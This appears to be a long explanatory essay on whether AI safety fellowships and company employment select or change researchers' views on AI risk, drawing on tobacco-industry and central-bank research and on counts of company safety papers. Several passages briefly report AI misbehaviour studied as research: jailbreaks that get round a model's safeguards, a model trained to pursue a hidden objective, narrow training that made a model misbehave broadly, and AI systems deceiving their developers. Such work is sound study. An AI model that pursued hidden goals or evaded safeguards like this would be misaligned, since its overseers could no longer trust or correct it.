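The Anthropic Fellows Program began as a pilot for 10 to 15 people. More than 200 have taken part since early 2025, according to Anthropic. Fellows spend four months on projects that Anthropic's researchers pitch and that fit the company's research priorities. They get about $15,000 a month for computing. More than 65% have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of fellows from past cohorts later joined Anthropic full time to work on AI safety. Anthropic says it has helped many more get safety jobs elsewhere.

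A hiring rate of 35% shows that the programme works as a recruitment channel, but not that Anthropic selects fellows for their opinions. The rate would be more informative if we also knew how many fellows received offers and how many declined them. If Anthropic made offers to critics and supporters alike and the critics declined, any shortage of critics among the hires would be due to the fellows' choices.

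In April 2026, OpenAI announced its Safety Fellowship, which it called a pilot to support independent research, with priorities including safety evaluation, robustness, privacy-preserving methods and the oversight of AI agents (OpenAI, 2026). Fellows can work remotely or in Berkeley at Constellation, a nonprofit that supports AI safety research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*. The Next Web noted that the announcement came hours after The New Yorker reported that OpenAI had dissolved two of its safety teams. The timing is not evidence of which applicants OpenAI accepted, though it may suggest a motive for the announcement. The first fellows finish in February 2027, so there is no hiring rate yet.

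Ownership of the fellows' work is less clear, because Anthropic's announcement does not say who holds the rights to it. Anthropic aims for public outputs such as papers, and its fellows have released an open-source tool for tracing a model's internal steps. The company also uses some of the work itself. One fellow devised a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) after seeing only a few examples, and Anthropic made it a key part of the protections on its released models. The contracts would show whether fellows can take unfinished work elsewhere or publish without the company's consent.

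### Screening for motivation

Programmes screen for motivation, which could become screening for opinions about companies. MATS tells applicants that the strongest candidates show "clear mission alignment" and that it wants people committed to safety, not just to a career in AI. USC Viterbi's *Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice for students, says that applicants should be interested in Anthropic's mission, which it describes as reducing the potentially catastrophic consequences of advanced AI. A critic of the company could honestly meet either requirement, but admission would depend on how selectors read the application.

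In 2023–24 MATS also graded fellows' theories of change, their accounts of how their work would make AI safer. Halfway through the programme, every fellow wrote a research plan setting out a threat, a theory of change and a project. Ten alumni marked the plans against a rubric, and the marks occasionally influenced who could stay for the funded extension. A grader who thought that trying to stop AI development was hopeless might have marked down a plan that depended on stopping it. One could check for this by comparing the marks for such plans with the marks for equally careful plans to work with AI companies.

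### Tests that could detect selection

If mentors select for the company-friendly view, sceptics should get in less often than equally skilled supporters. MATS's standardised tests already measure some of this skill. In 2023–24, 40% of accepted fellows had a perfect score on a coding test, compared with 15% of applicants, but mentors also rejected some applicants with perfect scores. Coding is only part of research ability, so a fair comparison would also use the test of research judgement and applicants' previous work.

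Data on applicants' views are also needed. MATS could ask every applicant to rate their agreement with each statement in the company-friendly view, and promise that an outside body would keep the answers sealed until all offers were out. Without that promise, sceptics who wanted a place would have reason to hide their doubts.

If the programme accepted 6% of supporters and 3% of equally skilled sceptics, an investigator would need about 750 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At MATS's acceptance rate, a cohort of 120 would come from roughly 1,700 to 3,000 applicants, so one or two cohorts should be enough unless sceptics rarely apply.

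Since people can apply to several streams at once, the same data could show whether company mentors are the ones who prefer supporters:

viewpoint gap = share of sceptics shortlisted − share of supporters shortlisted

company effect = viewpoint gap in company streams − viewpoint gap in nonprofit streams

In an invented example, company streams shortlist 8% of sceptics and 20% of supporters, a gap of −12 percentage points. Nonprofit streams shortlist 18% of sceptics and 20% of supporters, a gap of −2. The company effect is the difference between the two gaps, −10 points. Including only people who applied to both kinds of stream should largely cancel out differences in ability. This would miss sceptics who refuse to apply to a company stream, so the investigator should also report who applied where.

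An admission cut-off allows a different test, of what the fellowship does to the people it admits. If MATS advances everyone above a fixed test score, applicants just above and just below it should be nearly identical apart from luck. An investigator could compare their jobs and views two years later:

effect of the fellowship = difference in outcome across the cut-off ÷ difference in admission rate across the cut-off

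Suppose 20% of applicants just above the test cut-off are eventually admitted and none just below it are. If 14% of the first group and 10% of the second later work for frontier AI companies, admission raises the chance of working for one by an average of 20 percentage points among those admitted (4% ÷ 20%). This assumes that passing the test affects careers only through admission. If fellows took more company jobs but kept their views, the fellowship would have given them a route into the companies. If their views also changed, that would be evidence of adaptation.

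MATS has run something like a small version of this experiment. In 2023–24 the Google DeepMind mentor gave 30 people a month of remote training and kept ten, based mainly on a two-week research sprint. The other 20 had the same training but not the fellowship. One cohort of this size is too small to show much, but several years of such cohorts might.

The same comparison would work for hiring. The managers MATS interviewed wanted mentors to fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow's research judgement, speed, communication and independence. With those evaluations and the sealed survey answers, an investigator could check whether companies make fewer offers to sceptics than to equally rated supporters.

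## Whether risk estimates change after people join a company

Critics suspect that working for an AI company makes people less worried about AI. Admission and hiring records can't test this, because they only show whom a company lets in. Comparing staff with outsiders at a single moment can't test it either, because the staff may have been less worried to begin with.

### The before-and-after test

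Economists have a standard method for this kind of problem, called difference-in-differences. To estimate what a new law did, for example, they compare the change in places that adopted it with the change in places that didn't. For AI, an investigator would ask people for their estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, wait for a company to hire some of them, and ask everyone again:

selection = joiners' first estimate − outsiders' first estimate

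adaptation = change in joiners' estimate − change in outsiders' estimate

In this invented example, the two surveys are two years apart:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 20% | 18% | −2 |
| People the company hires | 14% | 10% | −4 |
| Gap between them | −6 | −8 | −2 |

The final gap between joiners' and outsiders' estimates is 8 percentage points. Six of those points are selection, because they existed before the company hired anyone. The other 2 are adaptation. Joiners' estimates fell by 4 points, but outsiders' also fell by 2, perhaps because everyone had read the same encouraging research. An investigator who ran only the second survey would have found the 8-point gap and might have attributed all of it to working at the company.

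The method assumes that, without the job, the joiners' estimates would have changed by the same amount as the outsiders'. That is most plausible if the outsiders narrowly missed getting the same job. People who turned down an offer are a worse comparison, since some may have declined because they were growing more worried. The first survey should also take place well before anyone applies. Someone who hopes to work at a company may start to view it more favorably months before joining, and researchers who first surveyed them the week before they started would attribute that change to selection.

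The share of the final gap that comes from adaptation depends on the scale. In the example, adaptation makes up a quarter of the gap in percentage points. But the odds that joiners assigned to catastrophe fell by 32%, while those that outsiders assigned fell by only 12%, and in log odds adaptation makes up about 37% of the gap. Both scales are valid, so investigators should choose one before they see the data.

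A shortage of people is a harder problem. If individuals' estimates typically shift by about 10 points in either direction over two years (a standard deviation of 10), an investigator would need about 390 joiners and 390 outsiders for an 80% chance of detecting an adaptation of 2 points. That would be most of the field's full-time researchers. With a more realistic panel of 20 joiners and 300 outsiders, the investigator could reliably detect only a difference of about 6.5 points or more.

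Even a clear result would not show whether company staff had become less worried for good reasons, such as what they had seen of unreleased models. Comparing them with government testers could help, because some testers also examine such models but own no shares in the companies. If the testers' estimates fell as much as the staff's, the cause would more likely be what both groups had seen than who paid them.

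### What tobacco-funded scientists believed

The best-known survey of industry-funded researchers' beliefs is *What scientists funded by the tobacco industry believe about the hazards* (Cummings, Sciandra and colleagues, 1991). It covered scientists with grants from the Council for Tobacco Research, which the cigarette industry sponsored and which was then spending $18 million a year on research. The vast majority believed that smoking was addictive and caused a wide range of serious, often fatal diseases. According to Time's *Smoke Gets In Their Eyes*, 93% "strongly believe" that smoking causes most deaths from lung cancer.

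The survey had no earlier round and no comparison group, so it can't measure adaptation. Among those who answered, though, funded scientists could have ended up at most 7 points behind unfunded ones, even if every unfunded scientist had strongly believed that smoking caused most lung cancer deaths.

The industry's money had not persuaded these scientists that cigarettes were safe, but it may still have helped the industry. Warner (1991), in *Tobacco industry scientific advisors*, quotes industry documents that describe a strategy of creating doubt about the harm from smoking, partly by funding research "into the gaps in knowledge". Independent scientists chose which projects received grants, but their board never publicly opposed the industry's position. In 1996, Science's *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* reported critics' argument that even researchers who stayed independent risked helping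 the industry claim that the science was unsettled. According to Time, the industry responded to the survey by saying that it sponsored studies without regard to their results. Even if true, this did not answer the critics, because a sound study of some other cause of lung cancer would have helped cigarette makers whatever its author thought about smoking.

The tobacco survey shows that an industry can benefit from researchers who privately disagree with it. If a survey found that safety researchers with company funding were as worried about AI as everyone else, that would be evidence that the funding had not changed how worried they were, but it would be little evidence about whether the funding had changed what they worked on.

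Beliefs about risk are an even weaker sign of capture in AI than they were in tobacco. A tobacco-funded scientist who thought cigarettes killed people was contradicting the industry's public position. Leaders of AI companies say publicly that their own products could be catastrophic, so an employee who agrees is not contradicting them.

### Central bankers judging their own policy

Economists have compared insiders with outsiders in far more detail. After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks bought huge quantities of bonds to stimulate the economy, a policy called quantitative easing (QE). The central banks' own staff wrote many of the studies of whether it worked. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) collected 54 studies by 116 authors on the effects of QE in the United States, the United Kingdom and the euro area, and compared the results by where the authors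 worked.

Central bankers' papers were more favourable to quantitative easing. All of those that reported on statistical significance found a significant effect on economic output, compared with half of the academic papers. For purchases worth 1% of a country's GDP, the estimated peak gain in output averaged 0.28% in papers with at least one central bank author and 0.11% in the others. Central bankers also used more positive adjectives in their abstracts.

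Fabo and colleagues then asked whether central banks rewarded welcome findings. They converted job titles to a six-point scale and looked at each author's next career move after a paper appeared. The 27 people in the sample made 33 moves: 19 promotions, four demotions and ten with no change in rank. On average, a one standard deviation increase in the reported effect on output was associated with an extra 0.59 of a rank, a little over half the step from economist to senior economist. The pattern held after they allowed for whether a journal had published the paper. It did not hold for effects on inflation, and it was no longer statistically significant when they added authors with no recorded career move within five years.

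Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, provided another check because its leaders had publicly criticised QE. If central bank researchers tend to agree with their bosses, Bundesbank researchers should have found weaker effects than academics did. Their estimates of the effect on output were 0.88 percentage points lower than academics' at the peak, while researchers at other central banks found stronger effects than academics did. But only two Bundesbank papers in the sample estimated the effect on output.

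Fabo and colleagues contacted the heads of research at 54 central banks, and 24 replied. Management at least sometimes assigned research topics at 17 of those 24 banks, and reviewed every paper before release at nine. Differences between central bankers' papers and academics' papers could therefore come from this filtering as well as from the researchers' beliefs.

The gap between central bank and academic estimates is itself disputed. In *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, Weale and Wieladek (2023) pointed out that a few central bank papers reported very large effects, and that ordinary regression gives such outliers great weight. With ordinary regression, going from no central bank authors to all central bank authors raised the estimated peak effect on output by 0.164 points. With two methods less sensitive to outliers, the increase was 0.062 and 0.018, neither statistically distinguishable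 from zero. Most of the other gaps in estimated effects also lost statistical significance, but the findings on tone and careers held up. Weale and Wieladek disclose that they wrote papers in the original sample, some of them while working at the Bank of England. Their reanalysis weakens the evidence for a gap but doesn't show that the gap is zero, since the median central bank paper also reported a larger effect than the median academic paper.

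Even a solid gap between central bank and university economists would not have been enough to identify its cause, because Fabo and colleagues recorded where each author worked when a paper came out and didn't follow economists who moved between the two. They acknowledge that people who believe in government intervention may prefer to work at central banks, and that they have no evidence either way. They also leave open which group is closer to the truth, since central bankers may understand their own policy better.

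The career test would be easier to repeat in AI than the before-and-after test, because it needs only published work and job histories. An investigator could check whether company researchers who publish reassuring conclusions are promoted faster than equally productive colleagues who publish alarming ones. The main obstacle is that some AI companies give most of their researchers the same title, "member of technical staff", so promotions are hard to see from outside.

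### What surveys of AI researchers can show

Most surveys of AI researchers measure opinion across the field at a single point in time. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The median estimate of the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

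Grace and colleagues surveyed another 1,580 researchers in 2024 and posted the results in September 2026. Alexander reports that most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. The 2023 survey asked about extinction in several ways, and the answers depend on the wording, so the two surveys together don't show a rise from 5% to 10%.

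These surveys recruit people who have recently published at conferences. Repeating them shows how that population's average opinion changes, but the average can change because different people are publishing. It also doesn't show whether someone who took a job at OpenAI between surveys changed their risk estimate.

Some surveys record respondents' employers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Of the 227 experts who gave a type of employer, 102 worked at universities, 12 in government and only nine (4%) at frontier AI companies. Nine people are too few for a useful comparison. If their estimates of a risk had a standard deviation of 20 points, their average would be uncertain by about 15 points either way.

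Some surveys have also compared people's views on AI risk before and after an event, but not before and after a change of job. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed the audience of an event at Harvard University. Before it began, their mean estimate of the risk was 50.5%, about three times the mean among the researchers surveyed in 2023. The Harvard question was worded slightly differently and was asked more than two years later, but much of the difference probably reflects who chooses to attend an event on AI risk. People who choose to work at an AI company could be just as unusual, so testing whether joining changes their estimates requires estimates from before they joined.

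No published survey appears to follow AI researchers across a change of employer. The survey best suited to doing so is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make accurate predictions. The institute asks the same experts about AI repeatedly over several years. If it also recorded job changes and regularly asked about catastrophe, it could compare the risk estimates of members who joined a company with those of members who didn't.

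### A detailed record from someone joining

Without such a survey, the best evidence comes from people who have publicly explained their decisions. They are not a representative sample, but their explanations can show which combinations of beliefs occur.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, mostly investigating risks from AI, before joining Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model Claude. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) gives an unusually full account of his views at the time. He was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than he thought the typical Anthropic employee was. In a passage that commenters on the LessWrong version quote, he gave a double-digit probability that companies like Anthropic would destroy humanity's future. He also wrote that no private company should be in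 a position to impose such a risk.

Carlsmith joined Anthropic because he thought it probably did more good than harm, and he felt worse about an AI industry without it. He said he was less sure of this than he would like, and that he might have joined even without believing it if he thought his own work there would do good. He therefore held much of the company-friendly view before his first day, along with a high estimate of the risk. If many recruits are like him, a survey of Anthropic's staff would find strong support for the company even if the job had changed nobody's mind.

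Carlsmith also thought the job might change his views. He described people as "quite epistemically permeable", meaning they absorb the opinions around them, and planned to keep in touch with people who saw AI differently. But he would not promise that his views would never move towards his colleagues', since he might learn something that justified the change.

His post could serve as the first half of a before-and-after test with one subject. It records how worried he was, what he thought of Anthropic and what he thought should happen to the industry. It is an imperfect baseline because he wrote it after deciding to join and showed it to both organisations' communications staff before publishing. If he became less worried over the next two years, nobody could tell from his case alone whether the same would have happened at Open Philanthropy.

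### Shares and colleagues

Like many company employees, Carlsmith was offered equity, which loses value if the company does badly. One commenter asked why someone who would help judge whether Claude was safe should accept it. An Anthropic employee with equity replied that it hardly affected their decisions, and that colleagues, status and the pleasure of being well informed were much stronger sources of bias. Another commenter objected that people don't notice everything that influences them. Carlsmith answered that the conflict of interest was real, but that he also cared about what the money could do for charity, his family and his own freedom. He decided to accept the equity for now and reconsider later.

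An investigator could test whether equity or colleagues influence employees' risk estimates more. AI companies sometimes let employees sell shares. If equity makes people play down risk, employees who have just sold most of their shares should become more worried than similar colleagues who kept theirs. But some employees may sell because they are already worried, so it would be more reliable to compare employees who were eligible to sell with those who weren't. If colleagues matter more, new employees' opinions should move towards those of whichever team they join, whether or not they own shares.

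### People who left

The best-known people to leave AI companies became more alarmed about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped found modern AI, left Google in 2023 to warn about its dangers and put the chance that it would destroy humanity at 10% to 50%. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Alexander reports both figures.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of working on pretraining there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards AI that improves itself. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not fully absorbed what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic understood the danger but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He called for the companies to agree on a slower pace, and said that preventing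 a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

None of these cases shows how the person's estimate changed on joining. Coxon might have been just as worried three years earlier, or he might have become worried because of what he saw at work. If so, employment raised his estimate, which is the opposite of what critics of the companies usually expect. The published estimates also aren't comparable, because some cover only extinction while others include a permanent loss of human control, and some cover the next ten years while others set no date.

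### Who leaves and who may speak

Departures can make a company's staff look less worried even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, of whom 80 put the risk at 10% and 20 put it at 40%. Their average is 16%. If half of the worried group resigns, the average among those who remain is 13.3%. That fall of nearly 3 points is larger than the effect of adaptation in the first example. A proper test would have to keep surveying people after they quit.

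The public hears much more from some former employees than from others. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) later reported 169 million views, 28 times as many as an earlier resignation by the OpenAI safety researcher Jan Leike had drawn. People who leave an AI company satisfied or bored don't attract such attention, so news coverage exaggerates how often people leave in alarm.

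Contracts can have the opposite effect by suppressing criticism. A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise a former employer, sometimes in return for money. Kokotajlo refused to sign one when leaving OpenAI, although this could have cost him $2 million in equity, according to Alexander. A critical post summarised in *What could be more topical on the EAF* reports that Anthropic put concealed non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, and stopped only after OpenAI's similar practice had drawn public criticism. Former employees bound by such clauses can still praise the company but can't criticise it. Without knowing how many people signed, nobody can tell whether the clauses suppress criticism more than news coverage amplifies it.

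Former employees may also keep their shares, so leaving doesn't necessarily end the financial conflict. Current employees may be more guarded in public than in private even if no contract restricts what they say. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers tone down their language in the press but express fear to colleagues. If he is right, comparing someone's old blog posts with their interviews as an executive would make it look as if their concern had fallen when it hadn't. Carlsmith anticipated some of this and settled the rules for his writing in advance. He needs Anthropic's approval to write about his work there, but he can write about AI in general if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He still expected informal pressure, and said that being unable to write what he wanted would be a strong reason to leave.

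Confidential surveys would avoid most of these problems if the companies released current and former staff from any contract clause that might stop them from answering. The questions would also need a fixed definition of catastrophe and a fixed date, so that a change in the answers reflected a change in people's views.

### Whether outsiders are just as worried

In October 2026, Alexander argued that AI company staff are no more likely to warn about AI's dangers than people who never worked for an AI company or have left one. As evidence, he cited the 2024 survey, in which a mostly academic group expressed considerable concern, and statements by Hinton, Kokotajlo, Coxon and others. He was arguing against the theory that AI companies invented the danger to advertise their products, distract from present harms or persuade governments to ban their competitors.

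The argument is strong against the theory that the companies invented the fear. If they had, most people with nothing to gain from it should not share it, but many do. However, Alexander counts Hinton among the experts unaffiliated with a major AI company. Hinton worked for Google until 2023, so he is better evidence about people who leave. The survey also covers AI researchers in general rather than safety researchers, and Alexander doesn't compare it with a matching figure for company staff.

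Equal levels of worry among employees and outsiders would not show that companies leave their employees' opinions alone. People who fear AI most may be especially keen to work on making it safe. If the job then lowered their risk estimates from 30% to 20%, while outsiders stayed at 20% throughout, a survey at the end would find no difference between the groups. Only an earlier survey, taken before the employees joined, would reveal that selection and adaptation had cancelled out.

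Alexander's evidence also covers only estimates of the risk, not views on what to do about it. For example, staff and outsiders could both put the risk at 15% on average even if 80% of staff and only 40% of outsiders thought frontier AI companies should continue training more capable models. The finding that 72% want more safety research doesn't show whether the two groups agree about continued training, since most company leaders would also want more safety research.

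The reaction to Coxon's resignation shows that people can hold similar views about AI risk and still make different decisions about whether to stay at a company. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day but stayed. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and as saying that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who continued to run the company, said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo.

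The three men disagree about whether a company that takes the danger seriously should stay in the race. The view that it should is the one from which Anthropic has the most to gain. Carlsmith already leaned towards that view when he applied. No one has yet surveyed his colleagues to find out whether most of them did too, or came to that view after they were hired.

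## Which topics are studied and which are neglected

Most scientists funded by the Council for Tobacco Research believed that smoking killed people, yet most of their projects had little to do with smoking. Funding can change what a field learns without changing what researchers believe, by changing which questions they study. Topics are also easier to observe than beliefs because anyone can count published papers, though it is hard to choose what to compare the counts with.

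### How to measure topic drift

Topic drift is a change in the share of research that a topic receives, relative to a stated baseline. To measure it, an investigator calculates the gap between a group's papers and the baseline at two dates:

gap = topic's share of the group's papers − topic's share of the baseline

topic drift = later gap − earlier gap

In an invented example, research on bias falls from 15% to 5% of company papers and from 20% to 15% of university papers. The company share minus the university share goes from −5 to −10 percentage points, a drift of −5. The company share falls by 10 points, but only 5 of those points count as drift, because the university share also falls by 5.

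One figure can also cover every topic at a given date:

total gap = half the sum of the gaps for all topics, ignoring minus signs

The total gap is the share of the group's papers that would have to change topic to match the baseline. The next example, also invented, compares one set of company papers with three baselines: how a panel of experts would divide research among the topics, how reported incidents are divided among them, and how university papers are divided among them.

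| Topic | Company papers | Expert priorities | Recorded harms | University papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems that deceive their developers | 45% | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| Cyberattacks using AI | 30% | 25% | 25% | 30% |
| Interactions between AI systems | 5% | 25% | 0% | 5% |
| Harm to users of released products | 20% | 10% | 70% | 25% |
| Total gap from company papers | | 20% | 50% | 5% |

Companies publish too much about harm to users relative to the experts' priorities, but far too little relative to recorded harms. Their attention to the topic hardly differs from that of universities.

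None of these baselines is neutral. Experts may have learned their priorities at the companies, and an important problem doesn't always need many papers. Records of past harm omit catastrophes that have never happened and overrepresent harms that lead to lawsuits. University output is the easiest baseline to collect, but if companies had shifted the whole field's priorities toward their own, university research would have shifted too, and the gap between company and university research would stay small.

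### What tobacco money paid for

Science reported that by 1994 the Council for Tobacco Research had given more than $243 million to 1,038 researchers. Many of the grants went to basic biology, such as how genes switch on and off, how cell receptors work and which genes can make a cell cancerous. Members of the scientific board that chose these grants told Science that tobacco companies had never interfered.

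The companies nevertheless found uses for this research. In 1990 a class of fifth graders wrote to the cigarette maker RJ Reynolds about the dangers of smoking. The company told their principal that the industry had set up the Council to look for any harmful effects, and that despite all the research, scientists still did not know what caused the diseases in question.

The Council sometimes funded work on smoking itself. One of its grants paid for a 1979 study by the epidemiologist Gary Friedman, which found more heart disease among smokers. The Council then issued a press release saying the study had not suggested cause and effect.

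Companies and their lawyers also chose 139 "special projects" themselves, bypassing the scientific board. These cost about $18 million between 1966 and 1991. In a 1992 opinion, federal judge H. Lee Sarokin observed that the Council's ordinary grants generally had nothing to do with the main health questions about cigarettes, while the special projects bore directly on them. He concluded that the industry gave the sensitive work to lawyers because it thought attorney–client privilege would let it hide bad results. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* reports that law firms also paid for some research directly, including projects on stress, genetics and low-protein diets as other possible influences on smokers' health. Theodor Sterling, who received more special-project money than anyone else, told *Science* that his work had been entirely independent and that until recently he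 hadn't known lawyers were involved.

Three cigarette companies founded the Center for Indoor Air Research in 1988, when the debate over smoking had shifted to second-hand smoke. The Center chose projects in two ways, which *Industry-funded research and conflict of interest* (Barnes and Bero, 1996) compared. Scientists reviewed some applications, while tobacco executives awarded other projects directly. From 1989 to 1993, the Center spent $11.2 million on the projects that scientists reviewed and $4.0 million on those that executives chose.

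Seventy percent of the projects that scientists reviewed were about indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke, while almost two-thirds of those that executives chose were about tobacco smoke. Most of the executives' projects measured people's exposure rather than the effects on their health. The executives' projects were also more likely to support the industry's position and to be cited in its arguments against smoking bans. Barnes and Bero suggest that the executives funded research to get evidence for hearings and lawsuits, while the reviewed projects may have given the industry credibility and drawn attention away from tobacco smoke.

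The 70% figure would not be suspicious by itself. A centre for indoor air research might be expected to study damp, dust and cooking fumes, and some of that work was surely worth doing. In a 1997 draft quoted in *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing*, the Center justified funding asthma research partly by saying that asthma was increasing and could be fatal, which was true. The research also suited Philip Morris, which was blaming children's breathing problems on damp homes, infections and heredity. The contrast between the two sets of projects is better evidence than either set alone, because the money, subject and period were the same and only the people choosing the projects differed.

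An investigator could make the same comparison in AI wherever company staff choose some of a fund's projects and independent scientists choose the rest. If both groups chose from the same applications, any difference in topics would have to come from the groups' choices.

Industries have also helped to plan public research, so it is a doubtful baseline. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* describes how the US National Cancer Institute invited tobacco companies to help plan a programme whose main goal was a safer cigarette. The institute thought the companies had expertise it lacked, and it would need them to put the results into practice. At about the same time, a government programme on tooth decay concentrated on ways to reduce the harm from sugar. Compared with these programmes, an industry that preferred research on safer products to research on using less of them would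 not have looked unusual.

### The pattern in other industries

A 2018 scoping review by Alice Fabbri and colleagues at the University of Sydney found 36 studies, covering many industries, of corporate influence on research topics. Nineteen compared topics by sponsor and found that industry favoured work on things it could sell, according to ResearchCareer's *Research risked by corporate distortion*. For example, medical companies tended to fund research on drugs and devices, and food companies funded more research on single nutrients, which they can add to a product, than on whole diets. Another seven studies used internal company documents, which showed industries promoting topics that helped their legal and political positions. The remaining ten questioned researchers, who were generally aware that sponsors could influence what they studied.

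The 19 comparisons each looked at one point in time, so they show gaps but not whether those gaps changed. Some figures are also hard to interpret without a comparison group. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a study by Fabbri and colleagues of projects sponsored by the food industry, in which 40% focused on lack of exercise and 10% on highly processed food. The industry appears to have steered research toward exercise, but how far depends on how often other funders study it.

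Researchers still disagree about whether industry ties distort university research. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on* cites studies that found a skew towards private needs and others that found no significant skew. It also criticises the methods on both sides, because interviews may miss influences that the interviewed researchers haven't noticed, and studies of direct sponsorship can't detect an industry's effect on people it never funded.

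### What AI companies published from 2022 to 2024

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) is the most careful count of company safety research. It found 80 relevant papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each to one of 11 categories. A paper counted if it appeared on a company's website or its first author worked there. The count is now more than two years old, so it is most useful as a baseline for measuring later changes.

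Human feedback, which means using people's judgements to train a model, accounted for 31 papers (39%). Interpretability had 19 (24%), robustness to unusual or hostile inputs had 10, and tests for dangerous properties had nine. These four categories made up 86% of the total. Only one paper was about model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately give a dangerous trait, such as deceptiveness, to study it. No papers were about control or multi-agent safety, which concerns the risks that arise when AI systems interact.

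A company may have worked on a topic even where the study counted no papers. Google DeepMind had a team working on games between multiple agents and had built Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation among AI systems. The study missed this work for reasons such as a title lacking the right keyword or a first author working elsewhere. It also put each paper in only one category, although some belonged in several. An earlier version of the study wrongly left out other papers because of errors in its code.

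To explain the pattern, Delaney and colleagues considered how each kind of research would affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products. Human feedback helps with all three, since a model trained this way is less likely to insult customers and much better at doing what they ask. Companies have little to gain from research on model organisms. It doesn't improve a product, it may alarm the public and encourage regulation, and a company that has demonstrated a danger in its own laboratory may find it harder to deny negligence later. Companies also have less reason to study how their systems interact with those of other companies, because it may be unclear who is to blame when something goes wrong.

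Commercial incentives explain interpretability research less well. Few customers notice it, and most of the papers came from Anthropic. Delaney and colleagues thought the company's history and values might be the reason.

They predicted that companies would gain little extra incentive to study three neglected areas: model organisms, multi-agent safety, and safety by design (building AI with methods that would allow stronger guarantees than today's methods do). They made partial exceptions for Anthropic, which had pioneered model organisms, and for Google DeepMind's multi-agent work.

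The prediction about model organisms now looks too pessimistic. In March 2025 Anthropic described a model it had trained to pursue a hidden objective, so that other teams could practise uncovering it. In June 2025 OpenAI published experiments in which training a model on wrong answers in one narrow subject made it misbehave in others, and investigated the cause. The OpenAI work is the stronger test of the prediction, because Delaney and colleagues had already expected Anthropic to continue this work. The prediction about multi-agent safety held up better, at least at first. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), a larger study that runs to March 2025, found research on the safety of AI agents "notably absent" from company output, even though agent products were already booming.

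A few papers are enough to disprove the claim that companies will never study a topic, but not to show how much the topic's share of research has grown. No one appears to have repeated the 2024 count with the same categories. That count found one paper on model organisms, and at least eight of the next 80 papers would have to be on the topic for the increase to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

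### Research on products already in use

Delaney and colleagues left out research on the effects of released products, so their count can't show whether companies neglect it. To measure this, Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, with authors at five companies (the three above plus Meta and Microsoft) or six leading American universities.

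Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words such as "risk", "privacy" and "alignment", which cut their collection of papers roughly in half. They then used an OpenAI language model to pick out the papers that were actually about safety or reliability, leaving 1,178, and to sort those into eight categories. When a paper had authors from several institutions, each institution got credit in proportion to its number of authors, so OpenAI got half a paper if two of the four authors worked there. Counted this way, 17% of the 1,527 papers from companies were on safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the 3,578 from universities.

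Strauss and colleagues found that companies' safety work increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, while their attention to bias declined and left that subject mainly to universities. This is the closest thing to a measurement of topic drift in AI safety. Part of the decline may be a change of labels. They note that companies increasingly treat bias as a matter of a model's personality, to be settled before release. A classifier could easily count a paper that takes this approach as alignment research, which would make the decline in bias research look larger than it was.

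For the risks of products in use, Strauss and colleagues searched the whole collection for keywords in eight areas. Their counts, with each area's share of all generative AI papers, were:

| Area | Company papers | University papers | Share of company papers | Share of university papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 0.6% | 1.0% |
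| Accuracy | 24 | 28 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 6 | 16 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Sum of the areas | 70 | 220 | 4.6% | 6.1% |

Using slightly lower counts, Strauss and colleagues report totals of 4% for companies and 6% for universities, and conclude that companies severely neglect these risks. Weighting the papers by citations gives about the same shares.

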